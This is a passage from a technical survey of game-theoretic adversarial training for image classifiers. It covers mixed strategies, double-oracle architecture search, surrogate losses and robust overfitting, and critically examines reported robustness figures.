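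Averaging in this way can destroy a mixed strategy. Averaging the weights of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives a classifier that always answers −1. If the attacker moves a point left or right with equal probability, the average move is zero, so the point stays where it is. In MAT the samples probably stay close together, so averaging does less damage, but then the distribution is close to a single strategy. The argument for an equilibrium doesn't extend to the single model that MAT returns.

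The reported gains are mostly in ordinary accuracy. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fine-tuning BERT-base with MAT raised the overall score from 81.48 to 85.11, compared with 84.48 for the best previous adversarial method. The score of the larger model RoBERTa rose from 88.93 to 90.35. Zhong and colleagues measured robustness on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead earlier language models. MAT scored between 0.2 and 2.3 points higher than the previous method SMART on the three test sets. But ANLI is a fixed set of questions, and Zhong and colleagues ran no attack against the finished models, so the results show that MAT is a good fine-tuning method but don't measure the models' adversarial risk.

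### Attackers that don't know the classifier

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, approach the game from the attacker's side. Their attacker can't inspect or query the target. It knows only the family of classifiers that the target belongs to, such as one architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. It therefore trains a generator, a network $g$ that turns an image $x$, its label $y$ and random noise $z$ into an altered image within the budget. A stand-in classifier $f$ from the same family trains at the same time to classify the altered images correctly:

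$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Because of the noise, the generator can alter the same image in different ways, so it is a mixed strategy. After training, it attacks a new image in one pass, without using the target's gradients. If its attacks caused at least a certain average loss for every classifier in the family, no classifier in the family could have a lower average loss against an optimal attacker.

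Bose and colleagues prove that the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter if the generator can be any measurable function and both the loss and the family of classifiers are convex. A family is convex if averaging the outputs of two members always gives another member. The classifier side then doesn't need to randomise, because under a convex loss the averaged classifier does at least as well as the mixture on every altered image. The set of all measurable functions is convex, as is the set of linear classifiers on fixed features, but the set of networks with one architecture is not.

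The convex loss matters too. In the earlier triangle example, randomising lowered the best possible error rate from 2/3 to 1/2 even though every classifier was allowed. Meunier and colleagues point out that earlier theorems rule out any convex loss as a good surrogate for the error rate under attack. We may therefore learn little about the game scored by error rate from an equilibrium for cross-entropy, which is convex.

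For linear classifiers with two classes and an $\ell_\infty$ budget, Bose and colleagues find the equilibrium explicitly. The classifier minimises the logistic loss after subtracting $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from its margin, and the attacker shifts every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the label. The attack formula assumes that no weight is zero, so it doesn't cover equilibria like the one in Balcan and colleagues' game, where the classifier ignores the non-robust features.

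On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned generator achieved an average relative improvement over the best earlier attacks of this kind of 29.9% against ordinary networks and 47.2% against defended ones. The attack worked best when the stand-in classifier performed well on clean images. Real targets do, so a stand-in that has adapted only to altered images is a poor model of them.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) directly solves a small game of this type, in which the attacker prepares perturbations on a substitute model and each side chooses between a defended and an undefended model. On CIFAR-10 the equilibrium is pure, and both sides always choose the defended model. On ImageNet it is mixed, and the defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, while the attacker prepares perturbations on an undefended model 5.28% of the time.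 So whether randomising helps depends on the data and the models, even when the two options are the same.

Other successors apply the game to language models. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains a text generator against a guardrail model that has to detect harmful inputs. The paper proves that the two converge quickly to an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that the players choose probability distributions directly, whereas training adjusts network weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other. One version builds on Nash mirror descent, in which a player responds to a blend of the latest model and a fixed reference model. That method is proven to converge only for strategies small enough to write out as a table. Research on randomised ensembles of classifiers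 also continues, for example with *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

### Gains smaller than the differences between attacks

In the image experiments, changing the attack can matter more than changing the training method. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested their CIFAR-10 mixtures with several attacks. The table shows BARRE's lead over independent training under each attack, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean BARRE was behind.

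| Attack | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.05 | 0.33 | 2.02 |
| PGD on the average loss | 0.48 | −0.78 | 0.02 |
| PGD on the averaged probabilities | 0.41 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| ARC | 1.32 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| ARC in random order | 1.58 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

With MobileNetV1, BARRE is less accurate than independent training under both versions of PGD but more accurate under both versions of ARC. The ARC results deserve more weight because ARC reduced every mixture's accuracy more than PGD did, but a lead of 0.34 points could easily change with a better attack or another training run.

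The same problem affects the comparison between a mixture and a single network. The four independent ResNet-18s score 54.50% under PGD on the average loss and 51.43% under ARC in random order. This 3.07-point difference is larger than the gains that Meunier and colleagues or Xie and colleagues reported, and neither group tested with ARC. Averaging losses can weaken an attack on a mixture, but a single network has only one loss, so this kind of error favours the mixture. AutoPGD with DLR may be less prone to it than plain PGD, but the true gains from the two groups' methods could still be smaller than reported, or zero.

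In Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, boosted adversarial training had the highest accuracy of all the methods under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, at 53.3%. When they added the DLR attack, its accuracy fell to 45.0%, the lowest of all the methods.

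## Experiments with the double-oracle method and architecture search

BARRE and FRAT train on fresh perturbations and then discard them. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the full double-oracle loop, with a growing list of strategies for each player and a linear program in every round. Its method for classifiers, DONAS-AT, also lets the classifier's oracle pick a new architecture each time. On CIFAR-10, DONAS-AT has a reported robust accuracy of 57.20% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 52.80% for AdvRush, the single-network method it builds on. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from mixing, because the paper omits several basic measurements and its pseudocode doesn't fully match its text.

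### From a proposal to image generators

Wang (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning with Double Oracle*, proposed using the double-oracle method for the game between learner and attacker in a two-page summary of doctoral research. (This is Kai Wang, not the Xinrun Wang who worked with Aung.)

*DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) first applied the double-oracle loop to image generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The two networks play a zero-sum game, and ordinary training alternates between them, much as adversarial training does. In each round, DO-GAN trains a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators. It then estimates the missing payoffs on a few batches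 of data and solves the restricted game.

In a test with points in eight clusters on a plane, an ordinary GAN produced points in only six of the clusters, while DO-GAN covered all eight. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images (lower is better). For the strongest of four base designs, the double-oracle loop lowered the FID from 24.83 to 16.56 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.98 to 6.32 on a set of celebrity faces. Each pass through the data took 44% longer with the loop, but training that design took 119.04 GPU hours instead of 143.28 because the loop stopped after 288 passes instead of 500.

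To save memory, Aung and colleagues capped the number of networks on each list. With a cap of 5, training on the eight clusters did not converge, because the method kept adding networks and removing them again. The small example with pruned lists cycled in the same way. With a cap of 10, training on the clusters finished in 0.56 GPU hours, and with a cap of 15 it finished in 1.00.

These results are only weak evidence that the loop helps classifiers. If one generator produces mostly cats and another mostly ships, picking one at random for each image gives more variety, whether or not there is an opponent. But the measured benefit of mixing classifiers depends on how good the attack is.

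### Searching for a robust architecture

Architecture search is the automatic selection of a network's structure together with its weights. DONAS-AT takes its search from Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, who started from a method called DARTS. DARTS trains a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate operation at every connection. The output of a connection is a weighted average of what its candidates produce:

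$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\;o(x).$$

The search adjusts the ordinary weights $w$ on half the training images and the architecture parameters $\alpha$ on the other half. At the end, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest $\alpha_o$. For example, if a connection has three possible operations with parameters 1, 0 and 0, their shares are about 58%, 21% and 21%. The final network keeps the first and drops the other two, which have a combined share of 42%, so it can behave quite differently from the supernet.

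AdvRush adds a preference for architectures whose loss curves little as the input changes. Near a clean image $x$, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the gradient points in the direction of greatest upward curvature $\lambda_{\max}$. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ then raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. Among networks with the same clean loss and the same size of gradient, the one with the least curvature is therefore the most robust. But a large gradient makes a network vulnerable even without any curvature, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples by Goodfellow and colleagues.

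Calculating $H$ for every image would take too long, so AdvRush uses the penalty

$$L_\lambda=\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\| ,$$

where $z$ is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and $h=1.5$. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this step changes each value by about 0.027, or roughly 7/255 if the values run from 0 to 1. The penalty thus compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at something close to an FGSM example. The search runs for 50 passes without the penalty and 10 with it, and it never trains candidate architectures adversarially, which keeps it cheap.

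Mok and colleagues then trained the chosen architecture and several others in the same way, with seven-step PGD. AdvRush reached 50.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 3.04 points more than RobNet-free, an architecture from an earlier search. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of AutoPGD, the third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth needs only the network's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so adding an attack can never raise the measured accuracy.

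Hand-designed networks soon did better. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes one that beat AdvRush by 1.5 points under AutoAttack with 1.7 times fewer parameters.

### One round of DONAS-AT

DONAS-AT starts with one classifier from an AdvRush search and one "attack" that leaves every image unaltered, the precaution that the three-round example suggested. Each round then goes as follows:

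1. **Search.** Start a new supernet. Update its weights on the training loss and its architecture parameters on the validation loss, adding the curvature penalty after the warm-up period.
2. **Extraction.** Keep the operation with the largest parameter at each connection.
3. **Attack.** Start a new perturbation $\delta$ at zero. At each step, draw a classifier $\theta$ from the classifier's meta-strategy and set
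$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{Clip}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$
4. **Fine-tuning.** Train the new classifier on images altered by perturbations drawn from the attacker's meta-strategy.
5. **Restricted game.** Measure the cross-entropy of every classifier under every stored attack, and solve the resulting table by linear programming.
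6. **Pruning and stopping.** Remove little-used strategies if a list is too long, and stop if the new strategies bring no improvement.

Aung (2022), in the thesis *Solving Large-Scale Planning and Deep Learning Problems*, describes the same method with identical results, and gives some settings that the later paper omits. The method uses each mini-batch four times in a row and stops when the improvement is below 0.005. The thesis gives the limit on each perturbation during training as "4.0", without a unit. If this means 4/255, the networks were trained with half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

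### How far each step is a best response

In DONAS-AT's pseudocode, only some of the steps respond to the opponent's current mixture:

| Step | Uses the opponent's mixture? |
|---|---|
| Search for weights and architecture | no |
| Extraction of one network | no |
| New perturbations | yes, through classifiers drawn from it |
| Fine-tuning of the new network | yes, through stored perturbations drawn from it |

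The text describes a search on perturbed data, but the losses in the pseudocode include no perturbations from the attacker's list. If the pseudocode is right, every search solves the same problem, and the architectures differ only because of random starting weights and the order of the images. The search would then not favor architectures that do well where the existing networks fail.

The attack is also rather crude. Its step size equals the whole budget, so each pixel can change only by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$. Steps against different classifiers can also cancel. In the earlier example of two classifiers with scores $1+x$ and $1-x$, an input at 0 and a budget of 2, a step against the first classifier moves the input to −2 and fools it. If the next step targets the second classifier, the input returns to 0, where it fools neither. With an even mixture and four steps, the input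 ends at 0 with probability 3/8, although a single step always fools one classifier. A better oracle would keep the most damaging perturbation it had found, as ARC does.

A more serious problem is that fine-tuning may train a network mostly on stored images that were altered to fool an earlier network. In round 1 the attacker's mixture contains only unaltered images, so the new network trains on clean data, while the attacker's oracle makes perturbations for the initial network. The next network then trains mostly on these perturbed images if the attacker's mixture gives them most of the weight. Pinot and colleagues trained the second network of their mixtures in this way, and such networks turned out to have almost no robustness of their own.

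If the pseudocode is complete, no network ever trains against attacks on itself, and a robust accuracy near 60% would be very surprising. The actual code may compute new perturbations during fine-tuning, which would make the networks robust in the usual way. Aung and colleagues say they adapted "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbations. Alternatively, the PGD attack in the final test may have missed most of the successful perturbations. The paper links to no code that would show which explanation is correct.

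The payoffs in the restricted game are cross-entropies, so the linear program can give more weight to a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose there are two classes, and one classifier is almost certain of the right label on 90% of the altered images but gives it a probability of only one in a million on the other 10%. Its error rate is 10%, and its average cross-entropy is about 1.38. Another classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on 60% of the images and 0.4 on the rest. Its error rate is 40%, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.67. If these were the only two classifiers, the linear program would put all the weight on the second.

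### Pruning and stopping in practice

The pruning rule in Aung's thesis removes the strategies with the lowest probability whenever a list exceeds its cap. It removes all strategies tied for lowest, so a mixture with equal probabilities would lose every member, though this is unlikely with real networks. A more realistic concern is that the rule can remove the unaltered images when the attacker has no current use for them. Nothing on the attacker's list then penalises a classifier that does badly on clean data.

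Aung and colleagues also tried a version of DO-GAN that stores only the two latest networks on each side. They penalised changes to the most important weights to preserve what the networks had learned earlier. This version did about as well as the one with ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the strongest design had an FID of 16.07 with two networks per side and 16.56 with ten. Two networks per side were therefore enough to produce good images, but they may not have been enough to reach an equilibrium.

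The stopping test has a fault, at least as the thesis describes it. A double-oracle method should compare a new strategy with the equilibrium of the old table to see whether it is an improvement. The method in the thesis instead adds the new strategies to the table, solves it, and then compares them with the new equilibrium. No strategy in a table can beat the equilibrium of that table, so this comparison can never reveal an improvement. One of the two stopping conditions is therefore always met, and the other is met as soon as one particular player's newest strategy gets a positive probability. The loop could stop just when it has found a useful strategy. The DO-GAN runs lasted for hundreds of iterations, so the code probably works differently from the description.

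### The reported robustness

Aung and colleagues tested DONAS-AT on CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are PGD with 20 and 100 steps.

| Dataset | Attack | ResNet-18 | RobNet-free | AdvRush | DONAS-AT | Lead over AdvRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 49.81 | 59.22 | 60.87 | 62.31 | 1.44 |
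| | PGD-20 | 45.86 | 52.57 | 53.07 | 59.57 | 6.50 |
| | PGD-100 | 45.10 | 51.14 | 52.80 | 57.20 | 4.40 |
| SVHN | FGSM | 88.73 | 93.04 | 94.95 | 95.91 | 0.96 |
| | PGD-20 | 69.51 | 88.50 | 91.14 | 91.40 | 0.26 |
| | PGD-100 | 46.08 | 78.11 | 90.48 | 91.83 | 1.35 |
| TinyImageNet | FGSM | 16.08 | 23.11 | 25.20 | 28.11 | 2.91 |
| | PGD-20 | 13.94 | 21.05 | 23.58 | 26.30 | 2.72 |
| | PGD-100 | 13.96 | 20.87 | 22.93 | 24.10 | 1.17 |

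DONAS-AT has the highest accuracy in every row. The figures for ResNet-18 and RobNet-free come from earlier papers, so the training and attacks may have differed. AdvRush is the most useful comparison because DONAS-AT uses the same search.

On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowers AdvRush's accuracy by only 0.27 points, which suggests that 20 steps were nearly enough for a single network. The same change lowers DONAS-AT's accuracy by 2.37 points. On TinyImageNet, the drops are 0.65 and 2.20 points. DONAS-AT's lead over AdvRush shrinks from 6.50 to 4.40 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.72 to 1.17 on TinyImageNet. The attack on DONAS-AT was still improving after 20 steps and may not have finished after 100.

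On SVHN, DONAS-AT's accuracy rises from 91.40% to 91.83% when the attack uses five times as many steps. A stronger attack shouldn't leave more images correctly classified. If the test drew a classifier at random for each image, chance could explain part of the difference, but the random draws would give each accuracy figure a standard deviation of at most 0.31 points on SVHN's 26,032 test images. The extra steps may also have raised the loss without causing more errors, as random restarts did in Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on the average loss. Testers usually avoid the problem by counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

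All the SVHN figures above 90% are somewhat suspect, for AdvRush as much as for DONAS-AT. Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 53.55% for an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on this dataset under PGD at 8/255. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 40 points, so the tests behind the higher figures may have used a smaller perturbation budget or a weak attack.

### How much comes from mixing

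Aung and colleagues don't state the attack budget for these tests, so readers can't reliably compare the results with those of other papers. They also don't report the clean accuracy of DONAS-AT, so readers can't tell whether it became less accurate on ordinary images as it became more robust, which often happens in adversarial training.

They also don't give the number of classifiers in the final mixture, their probabilities, or how the mixture classifies an input. It could draw one network at random, average them all or use only the best. Only a random draw would implement the mixed strategy that the linear program computes. The description of PGD refers only to attacking "the model", so it's unclear whether the attack took every network into account. If PGD attacked one network and another classified the input, the test would measure only how well perturbations transfer.

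Readers could at least calculate an upper bound on the mixture's accuracy, as for boosted adversarial training, if they had the probabilities and each network's own accuracy under PGD.

A real gain of 4.4 points is plausible in principle. If the members of a randomised ensemble had an average robust accuracy of 52.80%, the same as AdvRush, the mixture would need an average matching penny gap of 4.4 points to reach 57.20%. This is between the gaps of Dbouk and Shanbhag's independently trained CIFAR-10 networks and those of BARRE. But those gaps persisted under the ARC attack, whereas Aung and colleagues tested DONAS-AT only with FGSM and PGD.

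Even a confirmed gain could have causes other than the double-oracle method. DONAS-AT searches for and trains several networks, so a fair test would give AdvRush the same computation. One control would train the same number of AdvRush networks independently and draw one at random. Another would keep the final DONAS-AT networks but give them equal probabilities, to see whether the linear program helps. A third would search several times and report the best single network, since repeated searches alone might find a better architecture. The paper reports no such tests for classifiers.

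DONAS-GAN, the version for image-generating GANs, lowered the FID of the architecture search it started from on three image collections: from 10.87 to 8.93 on CIFAR-10, from 15.10 to 10.42 on TinyImageNet, and from 26.98 to 24.75 on STL-10. AlphaGAN, a different search method, did better than DONAS-GAN on STL-10 (22.43 compared with 24.75) and on celebrity faces (2.12 compared with 2.86).

In a simpler version, Aung and colleagues searched only once and took the five best generators from the supernet. They fine-tuned these one after another with a single discriminator, using equilibrium probabilities to steer each generator towards images that the earlier ones produced badly. On CIFAR-10, this achieved 93% of the full method's improvement, with an FID of 9.06. On TinyImageNet, it achieved 70% of the improvement, with an FID of 12.36 compared with 11.18 for the full method with five networks.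 Repeating the search in every round therefore contributed little on CIFAR-10 and more on TinyImageNet. The same could be true for classifiers, but nobody has measured it.

### Stored perturbations and new images

An attacker strategy that stores one perturbation for each training image is complete only if the game is limited to those images. On that finite set, the double-oracle method has a well-defined game to solve. But the strategy includes no perturbations for test images, so the attacker's equilibrium mixture doesn't specify how to attack them.

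The final tests avoid this by running PGD again on the test images, so they measure robustness to attacks that were never on the attacker's list. The linear program, however, chose the drawing probabilities using only the stored attacks. A network that has memorised how to classify the stored images will score well in the table and may get a high probability, even if it is weak on new images. Measuring the payoffs on images the networks had not trained on would help, but this requires attacks that work on new images.

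It isn't entirely clear what DONAS-AT stores. The text mentions a perturbed dataset, which suggests one perturbation per training image. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million numbers per attack, compared with 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. But the pseudocode has a single variable $\delta$ that carries over from one mini-batch to the next. In free adversarial training, this variable holds one perturbation for each position in the batch. If DONAS-AT stored only its final value, fine-tuning would apply perturbations to images they weren't made for. Their effect could then be close to that of random noise, which gave almost no protection in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues.

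A better choice would be to store the procedure that makes the perturbations. "Run PGD against network 3" applies to any image and takes almost no extra memory as long as network 3 is still on the classifier's list. "Run PGD against the mixture from round 5" also works if the method keeps that mixture's networks. The generator that Bose and colleagues trained is another such procedure, since it can alter an image it has never seen. With any of these, the attacker's equilibrium mixture would apply to test images, and its payoffs would be estimates for the underlying distribution, not only for the training set.

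### Compared with the best single models

RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a fixed budget for each dataset. Its standard evaluation is limited to deterministic classifiers, which rules out randomised ensembles but not ensembles that always average their members. The table lists DONAS-AT alongside single models on CIFAR-10. All the AutoAttack figures are for a budget of 8/255, though for AdvRush this is assumed from the usual setting.

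| Model | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | PGD-100 | 52.80% |
| AdvRush | AutoAttack | 50.04% |
| DONAS-AT | PGD-100 | 57.20% |
| RobustResNet-A4, 39.4 million parameters | AutoAttack | 61.10% |
| RobustResNet-A1, 19.2 million parameters | AutoAttack | 63.70% |
| Most robust model in *VanillaBench* (2026) | AutoAttack | 75.28% |

AutoAttack is the harder test, so the difference between DONAS-AT and the leading models is larger than it looks. AdvRush loses 2.8 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-100. If DONAS-AT lost the same amount, its robust accuracy would be about 54.4%, 21 points below that of the most robust model. A mixture could lose much more, as boosted adversarial training did when it was retested.

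The comparison isn't entirely fair to DONAS-AT, because its CIFAR-10 results date from 2022 and some of the leading models are far larger or train on additional images. But single models had already overtaken it by the end of that year. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports that RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh on RobustBench in December 2022. Among models trained without external or generated images, RobustResNet-A4 beat the previous best result by one point, with 120 million fewer parameters.

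## Where the guarantees stop: from the solved game to a classifier in use

If a double-oracle run has exact oracles and stops at a true equilibrium, no attacker in that game can push the classifier's expected error above the game's value. A classifier in use gets the same protection only if the payoffs were error rates, new images resemble the training images, the attacker gets one try without seeing which classifier was drawn, and every alteration stays within the budget. Each of these conditions can fail, and researchers have measured the effect for several of them.

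### Cross-entropy in place of errors

The minimax theorem applies to whatever payoff the game uses. Users care about errors, but networks train on cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution works for the classifier but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the classifier can guarantee few errors by lowering it far enough, but the attacker can raise it without causing any.

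Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation makes the network give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The answer is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which makes the answer wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation and fails to cause a misclassification.

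This can happen even with a linear classifier. Let the scores for three classes be $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and let an input of class 1 sit at (0, −1), with a Euclidean budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still correct. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) causes an error, because class 3 scores 0.57 and class 1 scores 0.43, but the cross-entropy is slightly lower (0.92 compared with 0.97). The cross-entropy attack treats the two wrong classes equally, when favouring one would cause an error. The attack on an average loss compromised between two networks in a similar way.

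Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. Let $f_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The negative margin

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

is positive when the wrong class $j$ beats the correct class $y$. Their two-level problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y} M_j(\delta).$$

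The attacker maximises the margin and the classifier minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Robey and colleagues prove that the perturbation with the largest margin causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation does. The proof assumes an exact maximum, which gradient steps may not find.

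Used as an attack on nine leading models from RobustBench, BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's with 30 steps from a single start, in about a fifth of the time. However, AutoAttack already included a targeted version of AutoPGD that matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so evaluators had largely corrected for the weakness of cross-entropy before the theory explained it.

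Robey and colleagues compared training with BETA to ordinary PGD training and to two well-known variants, TRADES and MART. They used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested each with five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, under any of the five attacks, for the network that did best on validation images and for the one at the end of training.

| Training attack | Clean, best network | Robust, best network | Robust, last network |
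|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

Comparing the best networks from each method, ten-step BETA is 0.7 points ahead of ordinary training and slightly behind MART. By the end of training, its lead over ordinary training is 4.7 points. The benefit is therefore mostly that BETA-trained networks don't deteriorate, and BETA takes much more computation. BETA also wasn't always the stronger attack. On the last PGD-trained network, ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 39.90%, while ten steps of BETA reduced it to 40.21%.

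### What a defender of the zero-sum game can answer

Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong. When a network gets an input wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The adversarial risk of any classifier therefore satisfies

$$R\ \le\ \frac{1}{\ln 2}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

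The right-hand side is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, up to a constant. If the average worst-case loss were 0.07, the risk could be at most about 10%. The bound is loose, and above an average loss of 0.69 it doesn't limit the risk at all. The two-level objective gives a tighter bound because it uses the loss at one perturbation instead of the highest loss at any allowed perturbation. Both bounds hold only if the attacks are exact.

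With two classes, the problem on the attacker's side disappears. Cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{M})$, where $M$ is the negative margin of the only wrong class, so the same perturbation maximises both cross-entropy and $M$. The two-level problem is then identical to the original min-max problem, and any remaining failure must come from the classifier's loss.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts an example by Meunier and colleagues in which the surrogate approaches its minimum while every input stays vulnerable. The same can happen in the earlier three-round game. If $f_3$ has scores $-1/n$, $+1/n$ and $-1/n$ at the three positions, its worst-case cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{1/n})$, which approaches $\ln 2$ as $n$ grows. No classifier can get below $\ln 2$, because the attacker's equilibrium mixture places both labels equally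 often at every position. Yet $f_3$ misclassifies every unaltered input, so its adversarial risk is 1 for every $n$, while the best possible risk is 1/2. Switching to BETA wouldn't help, since this game has two classes.

Frank and Niles-Weed work out exactly which losses avoid this. Write $\phi(\alpha)$ for the loss when the score in favour of the correct class is $\alpha$. Minimising the surrogate also minimises the adversarial risk, whatever the data, if and only if some $\alpha$ satisfies

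$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

No convex loss satisfies the inequality, including cross-entropy. A loss that equals 1 for wrong answers and falls linearly to 0 at a score of $\rho$ does satisfy it, since at $\alpha=\rho$ the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1. But this loss is flat wherever the answer is wrong, so those inputs contribute nothing to gradient training.

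*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for two-class data whose distribution has a density, a convex loss that passes the usual non-adversarial test works exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, the points where both labels are equally likely have total probability zero. In the three-round game, by contrast, the labels are equally likely everywhere. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that, for the losses that always work, the excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. For convex losses, its bound depends on the data. These theorems allow the classifier to be any measurable function, so they don't settle what happens with a fixed architecture.

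Robey and colleagues start from the zero-sum game scored by errors and change only how each player searches. A double-oracle method can do the same, and avoid most of the dispute, by filling its table with error rates and using surrogates only inside the oracles. The linear program and the upper and lower bounds on the game's value then remain valid, and a bad surrogate only makes an oracle's answer worse. DONAS-AT loses these advantages because it puts cross-entropies in the table.

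BETA's trick takes much more computation against a mixture, because an exact search has to cover every combination of which networks to fool and into which wrong classes. For four networks and ten classes, that is about $10^4$ separate searches per image.

### From training images to new ones

The methods described so far solve the game on a fixed set of training images, and the equilibrium's guarantees don't cover other images. This matters less in ordinary deep learning, where longer training rarely hurts accuracy on new images. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the robust error keeps falling on training images but rises on test images. They called this robust overfitting.

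| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The 8.2-point loss on CIFAR-10 is larger than any gain from BARRE or FRAT, so stopping one method early but not the other could easily make the worse method look better. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. They used test images to choose the stopping point, which makes the lowest error figures slightly too low. Regularisation and data augmentation did no better than early stopping,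 except for one method that used extra unlabelled images and gave erratic results.

The trouble starts when the learning rate, the size of each training step, drops partway through training. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the classifier gaining an advantage over the attacker. With large steps, the classifier can't memorise individual adversarial examples, and the two players stay roughly balanced. Smaller steps let the classifier draw intricate boundaries around single training images, while the attacker's strength stays the same.

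Memorising adversarial training images fails to generalise, and it also gives the attacker a new way to fool the classifier on test images. Suppose the attacker adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat. A classifier that memorises this image learns to associate the pattern with "cat". Real dogs in the test set have such patterns too, so an attacker can now make the classifier label a dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern already in the image.

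Wang and colleagues tested several consequences. They collected adversarial examples that fooled an early version of the network and showed them to later versions. The later versions classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been dropped, and fewer than 25% if it had not. For pairs of classes where training errors ran in one direction, such as cat to dog, test errors in the opposite direction rose. Raising the attack budget above about 10/255 reduced the overfitting, as one would expect if the attacker had recovered some of its strength relative to the classifier.

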